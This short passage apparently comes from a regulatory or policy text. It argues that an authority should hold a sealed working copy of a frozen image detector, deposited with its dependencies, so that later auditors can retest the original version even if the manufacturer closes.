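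The authority also needs a working copy of the frozen detector. Without one, nobody can test the original version on new images, and a later auditor can't tell a change in the traffic from a change in the product. The manufacturer could deposit a sealed copy with the software it depends on, which would keep its technology secret and let the authority run the test even if the company closes.
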